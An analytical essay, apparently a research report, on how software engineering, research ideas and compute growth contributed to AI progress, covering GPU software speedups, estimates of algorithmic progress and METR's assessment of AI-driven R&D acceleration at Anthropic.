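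The H100 improved less. Nvidia reported gains of up to 17% in the first six months. Between June 2023 and June 2024, 512 H100s became 27% faster on a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters). Nvidia credits better 8-bit kernels, a faster attention kernel, more overlap between arithmetic and communication, and a setting that moves electrical power from the chip's cache to its arithmetic units, which alone added 4%. Progress had almost stopped five months later, when Nvidia's *Peak Training* reported a total speedup of 1.3 times since the start.

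The newer GB300 has improved faster. Its speed in training DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, rose from 1,088 trillion operations a second per GPU in November 2025 to 1,648 trillion in June 2026, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records*. For the last three months of that period, when the speed rose by 27%, Nvidia lists the separate gains:

- more than 8% from fusing kernels and removing waits for the ordinary processor
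- 8% from hiding communication behind arithmetic
- 5% from faster code for sending tokens to experts
- 4% from dividing the model more evenly between groups of chips

These four gains multiply to about 27%. Nvidia also credits a switch to 8-bit attention but gives no figure for it. On a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, the first of the four gains alone made training 93% faster. Lambda, a cloud company, trained the small Llama 3.1 8B model 1.23 times as fast as in the previous MLPerf round, on the same GB300 system.

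Much larger gains usually start from poor code. Nvidia reports that software changes made DeepSeek-V3 training about six times as fast in TorchTitan, PyTorch's own training program, and nearly ten times as fast in JAX. Both were still slower than Megatron Core, the Nvidia software behind the 1,648 figure, so a developer already using Megatron Core would have saved nothing by switching.

### The yearly gain

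The periods between results differ, so a fair comparison needs a yearly factor:

$$\text{yearly factor} = \left(\frac{\text{later speed}}{\text{earlier speed}}\right)^{12/\text{months between}}$$

| Chip and workload | Months since first result | Gain | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, average of five models | 0 to 16 | 1.63 times | 1.44 |
| A100, average of five models | 16 to 23 | 1.11 times | 1.20 |
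| H100, GPT-3-sized model | 0 to 12 | 1.27 times | 1.27 |
| H100, GPT-3-sized model | 12 to 17 | About 1.02 times | About 1.06 |
| GB300, DeepSeek-V3 | 0 to 7 | 1.51 times | 2.04 |

As a rule of thumb, engineers improve performance on fixed hardware by a factor of 1.35 in the first year, 1.1 to 1.2 in the second, and little after that, for a total of about 1.5. The A100 did better, and VentureBeat's *Nvidia and Intel show machine learning performance gains* quotes an Nvidia manager who put its gain at more than two times. The GB300's factor of 2.04 assumes that its early pace will last a full year, which is unlikely. It is also a less reliable measure of human work, because Nvidia's AI agents were writing kernels by 2026.

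In the H100's first year, engineers gained 1% about every 15 days, so AlphaEvolve's 1% gain was equivalent to about two weeks of their work on a new chip. On a mature chip, with gains of 6% a year, it would be equivalent to about two months.

### Serving on the same chip

On MLPerf's inference benchmark, the GB300's throughput on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose between September 2025 and April 2026 by a factor of 2.77 with limits on response time and 1.68 without them. On the older Llama 3.1 405B, the factors were 1.52 and 1.21. Nvidia attributes the DeepSeek gains to faster and fewer kernels and to a better division of requests between GPUs. These software changes raised DeepSeek-R1's throughput more than replacing a GB200 with a GB300 had. Judging from Nvidia's figures for September 2025, the newer chip had raised it by a factor of 1.25 with the limits and 1.45 without them.

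In the next round, in September 2026, software improvements increased performance by up to another 1.6 times, according to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. That figure is the best result among many, and chip makers choose which results to advertise.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, runs a more independent test called InferenceX, which repeatedly tests the same chips with the latest open software. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that the B200's throughput doubled at some response speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. AMD's MI355X gained as much in under two months. The H200, an older chip, did not improve in four months with Nvidia's serving software, because it was already close to its theoretical limit. vLLM's updates in 2026 likewise helped the B200 more than the older H100.

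When a new model comes out, engineers may have to start optimizing again, even on a chip they know well. When DeepSeek V4 was released in April 2026, a B200 system produced about 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt of power at a fixed response speed. Six weeks later it produced nearly 500,000, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). Performance on AMD's MI355X rose a hundredfold over roughly the same period, almost entirely because engineers wrote kernels for operations that had been running on generic PyTorch code. Moving the model's experts from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers also contributed. On another new model, Qwen3.5, the MI355X's peak rose from 1,300 to 6,400 tokens a second per GPU between February and May, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research*.

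The most room for improvement remains in serving a single user very fast. Memory speed would allow eight B200s to generate up to 3,047 tokens a second for one user of the model GLM-5, but the fastest conventional system managed 256. The GPU spends most of its time starting and stopping kernels. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes how TileRT, a newer program, reached 494 tokens a second by compiling the whole generation process into one kernel that runs continuously. But TileRT serves only one request at a time, so each GPU does less work in total and a token can cost more. Nvidia claims that performance on the GB200 rose up to fivefold in four months, but that also applies only to work that needs fast responses.

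### Four versions of FlashAttention

FlashAttention's history shows how a new chip undoes engineers' progress on a single operation. The table gives the highest share of the chip's 16-bit peak that each version reached, as published in its developers' papers:

| Version | Year | Chip | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | 2022 | A100 | 40% |
| FlashAttention-2 | 2023 | A100 | 73% |
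| FlashAttention-2, on the next chip | 2024 | H100 | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | 2024 | H100 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | 2026 | B200 | 71% |

The second version divided the work better between the chip's processors. It was 1.7 to 3.0 times as fast as the first, but *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports a speedup of at most 1.3 times for whole training runs. By Amdahl's law, attention must have taken at least 35% of the time in the run that gained 1.3 times, which is a large share. The models were small, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters.

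On the H100, the same code reached only 35% of the peak because it didn't use the new chip's ability to move data and multiply matrices in the background. The third version did, and it calculated the softmax for one block while the tensor cores multiplied matrices for another.

*Attn-QAT* (2026) explains that the B200 multiplies matrices roughly twice as fast as the H100 but calculates exponentials, which softmax needs, no faster. Softmax therefore became a bottleneck. FlashAttention-4 approximates some of the exponentials with polynomials instead of waiting for the chip's exponential unit. It also skips many of the rescaling steps, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

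Changing the number format also creates new work. The B200's tensor cores multiply 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones, but a 4-bit version of FlashAttention-4 reached about 3,000 trillion operations a second on the closely related GB200, less than twice the 16-bit speed. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) then tested the kernel on a B300, which has 1.5 times the 4-bit peak and twice the exponential speed. On one long input, the B300 was slightly slower, at 2,945 trillion operations a second against 2,998. The B300 in the test also had 148 processors to the GB200's 152, so code that launched more than 148 pieces of work at once left most of the B300 idle while it finished the last few, a problem that recompiling fixed.

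### Why utilisation has not risen steadily

The same thing happens with whole training runs. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022), Google's paper on its PaLM model, calculated utilisation for several early runs. Meta published its own figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| Model | Year | Chip | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | V100 | 21% |
| Gopher | 2021 | TPU v3 | 33% |
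| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2022 | A100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | H100 | 38% to 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | H800 | 41% of 16-bit peak, 20% of 8-bit peak |
| Beam | 2026 | B300 | 21% |

The DeepSeek-V3 figures are estimates. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 1,540 tokens a second per chip. Nvidia's benchmark of the same model implies about 260 billion operations per token, so each chip did about 400 trillion useful operations a second.

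Useful work per chip rose about 15-fold from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B. The newer chip's higher peak speed accounts for a factor of eight. Better utilisation accounts for a factor of slightly less than two, or about 17% a year, but utilisation didn't rise from PaLM onwards.

Chips' peak arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory and network speed, so the same program uses a smaller share of each new chip's peak. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the peak again, but it doesn't double the speed of communication or of many small operations. The H100 reached 904 trillion operations a second on the GPT-3-sized model, about 46% of its 8-bit peak. The GB300's first result on DeepSeek-V3 was about 22% of its 8-bit peak, and seven months of work raised this to 33%. Model design explains part of the difference, because DeepSeek-V3 sends tokens between chips far more often than GPT-3 does.

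A lower percentage can still mean cheaper training. At 33%, the GB300 does nearly twice as much useful work per second as the H100 did at 46%.

### What DeepSeek's engineering saved

DeepSeek-V3 became famous for costing little to train. Nvidia notes that the model has 671 billion parameters but activates only about 37 billion for each token. This architecture reduces the number of operations, but DeepSeek's engineers had to make it run well on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes three main measures they took.

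First, they used 8-bit numbers for most of the large multiplications. These numbers cover a narrow range, so one very large value can cause small values around it to round to zero. The engineers gave every group of 128 values its own scale, so a large value affects only its own group. They also moved partial sums to more precise arithmetic units after every 128 multiplications. In tests on smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run.

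Second, they overlapped communication with arithmetic. The experts are on different servers, and sending tokens to them and back took about as long as the arithmetic. A schedule called DualPipe feeds batches into the chain of chips from both ends, so a chip can work on one batch while it exchanges data for another.

Third, they wrote their own communication kernels. These occupy 20 of the chip's 132 processors and leave the rest free for arithmetic.

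Without the overlap, the run could have taken up to twice as long. The 8-bit format can at most double the speed of the multiplications, and DeepSeek published no figure for the whole run.

Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B separates the effect of engineering from that of architecture. Meta trained Llama in 16-bit numbers and used about 1.98 million H100-hours per trillion tokens, while DeepSeek used 0.18 million H800-hours, 11 times fewer. Llama uses all its 405 billion parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, so the architecture accounts for practically the whole difference. DeepSeek's engineering kept the new architecture and the slower links between chips from cancelling this saving, but it did not beat Meta's rate. Chips in both runs did about 400 trillion useful operations a second.

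### What agents could repeat

Much of this work applies known ideas to new code. In 2020, Nvidia named CUDA Graphs, which let a GPU run a long series of operations after a single command, as one of its big improvements. Nvidia first used them in its language-model submissions in 2024, and for a full training step of a model like DeepSeek-V3 in 2026. For each new use, engineers had to find and remove whatever interrupted the series.

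Such work has the quick, clear test that agents need. All four gains that Nvidia measured on DeepSeek-V3 are of this kind, so agents could plausibly have found most of that 27%. Tuning a system's settings is even easier to automate. To improve serving on the GB200, Nvidia simulated more than 250,000 configurations and used about 1.4 million GPU-hours for tests, according to Digital Citizen. That produced 38 major improvements and four times as many tokens per megawatt on one DeepSeek workload. Over 90% of the improvements also apply to other models.

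A new number format is harder, because engineers have to train a model for a long time to learn whether the format hurts its quality. New designs may be harder too. SemiAnalysis wrote in August 2026 that agents speed up tuning within known templates but new transformations still need experts. GPT-6 Astra has since beaten expert kernels without seeing the experts' designs, so this may already be changing.

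If agents only make the improvements engineers would have made anyway, they help by making them sooner. Suppose a chip is used for four years, and engineers raise its speed steadily to 1.5 times the original over the first two. Over its life, the chip does 5.5 years' worth of work at the original speed. If agents reach the same speed in three months, it does 5.94 years' worth, or 8% more. In the first year alone, it does 28% more work than it would have with engineers.

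This saving recurs with every new chip. The next opportunity is already here with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system. Nvidia (2026) reported in November that it trains up to twice as fast as the GB300's generation, and Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, expects software to keep raising its speed. But the saving doesn't compound. Getting mature software early on three chips in a row gives 8% more work from each, not 26% more from the third. Developers who always train on the newest chips benefit most, since they do much of their work in each chip's first year. A company that buys the same chips two years later gets the mature software anyway.

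## How much past algorithmic progress came from engineering, ideas and compute

Between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to train a large language model to a given level of performance probably fell by a factor of several thousand. Systems engineering also made each operation cheaper, but only by a factor of about two to five. Most of the saving came from research ideas, but the two biggest ideas became more valuable as training runs grew, so some of the saving was due to growth in compute.

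### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate is statistical. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on a few standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss *L* from its number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens *D* in its training text:

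$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods work like extra parameters and extra text, and that this bonus grows at a constant rate. A model from year *Y* counts as having

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y - Y_0)}$$

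where *Y*₀ is a reference year. Training compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, so the rates *a* and *b* add up to the growth rate of effective compute, the computation an older method would have needed for the same loss.

The fit implies that the computation needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues extrapolate a gain of about 22,000 times from 2014 to 2023. Later work often gives the same total for 2012 to 2023, which lowers the yearly gain from 3.0 times to 2.5 times. The total is doubtful because halving every 8.4 months for nine years would give only about 7,400 times, and Ho and colleagues, who call their extrapolation naive, found no gain as large as 10,000 times in their data.

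Over the same nine years, the computation used in training grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor lowered the loss, averaging over the orders in which the factors could be added. They credit 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets and 5% to 40% to better methods.

This approach leaves out kernels and utilisation because its formula contains only parameters and tokens. A kernel that does the same arithmetic in half the time doesn't change the result. The paper's introduction lists FlashAttention among the field's important advances, but its method doesn't measure any saving from it. Any gains engineers made on fixed chips therefore come on top of the 22,000. The 22,000 does include gains from cleaner training text, because the formula doesn't separate better text from better use of the same text.

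### What small experiments can explain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues looked for the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, experiments that swap one part of a modern model for an older equivalent and measure how much more computation the model needs. They ran these on a small, 3.6-million-parameter transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

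| Newer part | Older part | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simplified normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Best learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 |

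Multiplying the gains from separate changes overstates the total. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once and found a gain of 1.33 times, whereas multiplying the separate results gives 3.55. For the whole path from the best earlier design to the modern transformer, they measured a gain of 7.9 times rather than 21.7. They compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

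The experiments left out some advances that are hard to test on tiny models. Published estimates put the gain from mixture-of-experts designs at up to 2 times, from better data at up to 3, and from better ways of splitting text into tokens at about 1.6. Multiplying these by the 7.9 gives a total gain of about 76 times, and 22,000 is still about 290 times larger than that.

### Two ideas that gain from scale

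Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale-dependent improvements, whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the size of the training run. The most important is the transformer, introduced in 2017. Many earlier language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-length summary. A transformer uses attention to access every earlier token directly.

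The researchers trained both kinds of model at many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. In both cases, the loss above an unavoidable minimum of 1.9 followed a power law in the training compute *C*:

$$L - 1.9 = kC^{-s}$$

The constant *k* differs between the two designs, and so does the slope *s*, which is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows how the transformer's gain depends on the compute it uses:

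$$\text{gain} \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067 \,-\, 1} \approx C^{\,0.39}$$

The gain therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute. It also grew within the experiments, from 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 to 29x at a loss of 4.4.

The experiments measure the difference in slope but not its cause. One plausible reason is that an LSTM's fixed-length summary loses details that a larger model could have used. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, likewise found that the most valuable advances tend to depend on compute, and that the compute-dependent ones they studied all act directly on attention. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with only a 7.2-fold gain, but they used a formula in which it lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale.

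The other idea is about how to divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla work showed that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate as compute increases. For a run of 10²² operations, the older advice gives a model with 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues use for the Chinchilla rule gives about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens.

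The two rules give nearly the same advice at the small scales Kaplan and colleagues tested, but differ more at larger scales. The newer rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. These figures assume that developers followed the older rule until the newer one appeared, and nobody knows how many did.

For a run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023, the reconstruction is

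$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}360$$

where 352 is the gain from the transformer, 3.7 the gain from Chinchilla scaling and 2.6 the gain from everything else, including mixture of experts. (The rounded factors give slightly more.) Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. The transformer accounts for 72% of the total, Chinchilla scaling for 16% and the rest for 12%, so the two scale-dependent ideas make up 88%.

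### How far the extrapolation reaches

The weak point is that the conclusion extrapolates far beyond the experiments. Every model in the scaling runs had fewer than 30 million parameters. Anson Ho, who also co-led the earlier statistical study, points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations. The result depends on extending the fitted lines to runs of more than 10²² operations, about five orders of magnitude larger.

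A small error in slope becomes a large error over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the constant *k* fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, though this also changes the losses they had measured. Ho's essay gives another total from the same project, more than 20,000 for a larger run, and Tadepalli gives 6,930.

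The LSTMs may also have had an unfair disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well and nobody made a similar effort for LSTMs. On the other hand, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers may gain more on longer texts. The finding that the two scale-dependent ideas accounted for most of the gain is more reliable than the estimate of the total gain, because it held in all of these tests.

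The result also means that a yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on the model used as the baseline and on the developer's compute budget. If developers invented nothing and kept training the same kind of transformer on ever more compute, their models would seem to become about 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The same models would show no progress relative to an ordinary transformer. Developers whose budgets stay small gain much less from algorithmic progress. At 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues put the whole period's progress at perhaps 20 times, less than the 32 times they credit to hardware over a decade.

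### Whitfill's correction

Ho and colleagues assumed that every developer in a given year had equally good methods. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) explains how this could distort their result. Developers choose how much text to use after seeing how well their methods work in small tests. If those with weaker methods compensate by using more text, the extra text will appear to help less than it does. The formula will then overstate how much of the improvement over time came from better methods. It will understate this if the developers with the best methods also use the most text.

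Whitfill found one sign that the estimate is too high. The exponent *β*, which measures how much extra text helps, is about 0.04 in the statistical fit but about 0.37 in controlled experiments. Calculating the growth rate of data efficiency involves dividing by *β*, so the experimental value gives a rate about nine times lower.

The factor of nine applies to the growth rate, not the total. A gain of 2.7 times a year corresponds to a continuous growth rate of 0.99. A ninth of that is 0.11, or 1.12 times a year, which compounds to 3.4 times over 11 years. Dividing the total of 22,000 by nine would leave about 2,400, a much smaller correction. But Whitfill analyses only data efficiency and calls the factor a first-pass estimate, since the two values of *β* could differ for many other reasons. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the estimated rate was 16.5% or 93%, depending on how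 developers chose their datasets.

### Better data and post-training

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test the effect of training data, which may matter more than any change in model design except the transformer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, replacing the oldest text collection with the newest improved performance as much as using 12.0 times the compute, while replacing the oldest recipe with the newest was equivalent to only 3.7 times.

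The oldest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest draws on the whole web and uses a trained classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. Moving to the newest data and recipe together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains, which is 44 times.

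These models were tiny, and Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large ones, which have more capacity to learn from poorer text. They also think their measure undervalues model research. They think this research mainly made larger runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking too long. They count kernels such as FlashAttention among the advances that did this.

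*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) makes a similar case for data, but Millidge sees signs that new architectures, the optimizer Muon and reinforcement learning have begun to contribute more. Ho's essay supports the argument by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency had improved 10 times a year, his best guess for recent progress, the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. He suspects that better data and scale-dependent improvements both help explain how efficiency could have grown so much, but he isn't sure they are enough to explain all of it.

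Some of the apparent gain from data really comes from compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT.

Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, is harder to measure because developers rarely publish how much compute it takes. Epoch AI's essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on some benchmarks as models with 10 times the training compute, though their answers cost more to produce. Ho's guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, is meant to include such gains. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the rate directly from pairs of models with similar scores, and got values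 from 2 to 400 times a year. They had too few models to test whether the gains depend on scale.

### What falling inference prices add

Prices offer a separate check because they cover models whose training compute is secret. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues attribute the yearly fall in the price of a given benchmark score to competition, cheaper hardware and algorithmic progress. To remove the effect of competition, they look at open models, which any company can host, so the price should stay close to the cost of running them. They then remove the fall in hardware costs, which they put at 30% a year, or a factor of 1.43, and call the remainder algorithmic progress.

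The table shows the result for science questions (GPQA Diamond) and mathematics (a mock version of the AIME contest). The competition factor is the price fall for all models divided by the price fall for open models.

| Yearly factor | Science questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Total price fall | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Competition | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Remainder | 3.2 | 3.3 |
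| Remainder's share of the fall, in logarithms | 70% | 48% |

Competition thus explains about 9% of the price fall on science questions and 37% on mathematics, while hardware explains 21% and 15%, respectively. The remainder is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8 on science questions. When the researchers included every open model, not just the cheapest at each score, the remainder on science questions was 0.85, which means prices rose slightly after adjusting for hardware. That result is also consistent with a modest fall.

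Unlike the training estimates, the remainder includes systems engineering, because adjusting for cheaper chips does not remove savings from better kernels. If serving software on a given chip improves by a factor of 1.35 a year, the rule of thumb for training in a chip's first year, it would account for about a quarter of the remainder. This is a rough guess because serving gains vary widely.

The remainder also includes savings that developers got by using more compute in training. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual so that it answers as well as a larger one. According to research that Tadepalli cites, cutting inference compute by a factor of 10 this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

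### Yearly rates

The table converts the main estimates to yearly factors:

| Estimate | Period | Total gain | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2014–2023 | 22,000 | 3.0 |
| The same total over the longer period | 2012–2023 | 22,000 | 2.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large runs | 2012–2023 | 3,360 | 2.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs plus published estimates | 2012–2023 | 76 | 1.5 |
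| Upper limit for the ablated changes | 2012–2023 | 10 | 1.23 |
| Patel and Han, data and models | 2019–2025 | 15 | 1.57 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, inference prices | 2024–2025 | – | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, including post-training | Recent | – | 10 |
| Utilisation, from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 | 2020–2024 | About 2 | 1.17 |

Large runs show faster progress than small ones, as one would expect if the biggest gains depend on scale. GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, doesn't fit this pattern. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match it fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They attribute the fall to algorithmic progress, but faster kernels and newer chips can also reduce training time.

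*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The 8-month figure is the statistical estimate for training, the 6-month figure is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the 7½-month figure comes from inference prices. They measure different things and there is no particular reason for them to match, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

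### Sorting the gains

Utilisation roughly doubled between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1. Combined with the 3,360-fold fall in operations, this cut the cost of reaching a given capability about 6,700-fold, before any change in the price or speed of chips. The table uses logarithms to divide the credit for this total.

| Source | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Systems engineering | 8% | 6–17% |
| Research insight | 60% | 11–92% |
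| Growing compute | 32% | 0–81% |

The estimate of systems engineering's share is the best supported of the three. Its low end uses the 22,000-fold estimate for the fall in operations instead of the 3,360-fold one. Its high end is based on a guess that engineers contributed a factor of five instead of two, because utilisation would have dropped with each new chip if they hadn't rewritten their kernels.

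How to divide the gains between insight and compute is a judgement, and the same measurements allow very different answers. At the scale of 2017, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77 times. By 2023, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together were worth about 1,300 times. The middle estimate credits insight with the factor of 77 and a further 2.6 from other changes, and credits growing compute with the remaining factor of 17 (1,300 divided by 77). Compute's share could be as low as zero, if inventors get credit for everything their ideas later made possible, or as high as 81%, if compute gets credit for every gain that depends on scale.

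Data work doesn't fit neatly into any of the categories. Filtering web text changes what a model learns, so it isn't systems engineering as defined here, but it consists largely of writing code and testing the result. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could make this kind of progress just by trying different datasets. AI-written code could therefore affect far more than the 8% for systems engineering.

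The ideas also depended on code and experiments. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens of a text at once, which suits a GPU, while an LSTM has to process them in order. The transformer was therefore partly an engineering advance, and operation counts don't measure that part. Experiments also used a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

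Compute's share is larger when the question is what made models better rather than what made a given capability cheaper. If we include the millionfold growth in training computation and treat the two slightly different periods as one, compute accounts for about 73% of the total, insight 24% and systems engineering 3%. Compute's share is within the 60% to 95% that Ho and colleagues credit to scaling.

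These shares describe a period in which developers expected far more compute every year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this expectation may have led developers to look for methods that work well at large scale rather than ones that help with a fixed amount of compute. If so, the gains measured at fixed scale are small partly because developers did little to look for them, and they may understate what researchers could find if compute stopped growing.

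## METR's measurement of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had before October 2025, and AI probably accounts for most of the difference. METR reported both findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. The report is the strongest outside evidence so far that AI speeds up research at a leading developer, but it is weaker evidence about cost, because models can improve faster while each new training run becomes more expensive.

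### What METR examined

METR's researchers spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic, working the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs between them. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also lists employee surveys. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

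Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR did get those models' benchmark scores and the dates on which most employees could start using them. With only the public models, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single leap with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

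### The capability index

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch's method gives each model *m* an ability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*, plus a slope *α* for how sharply scores rise with ability:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Fitting all the results at once puts old and new models on the same scale, even if they were tested on few of the same benchmarks. Comparing points gained per year makes sense, but calling one model twice as capable as another does not, because the scale has no natural zero.

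In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In a comment on METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

The true uncertainty is wider than the interval. As Brinsa explains, the interval covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. If the hardest tasks lie further apart on the scale, the same test results count as more points. These alternatives gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

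When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the lower figure may not be a good guide to Anthropic's own progress.

The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. dprkay finds that a jump in scores with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope, fits the data quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but part of the past year's gain would be a one-off. A slow stretch before late 2025 could also make the change look larger than it was. In addition, the best models already solve most of the tasks in more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell strong models apart.

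Most of METR's team estimated a speedup of about 2 times on well-specified tasks, based on the index and non-public evidence, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Some close observers had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Why METR credits AI with about 80%

METR's subjective guess is that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, this would mean that AI raised it from 1 to 1.8 and other factors raised it from 1.8 to 2.

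METR has made part of its reasoning public. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so Anthropic did not get the extra progress simply by enlarging its training runs more quickly than before. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, and attributed it to the arrival of reasoning models.

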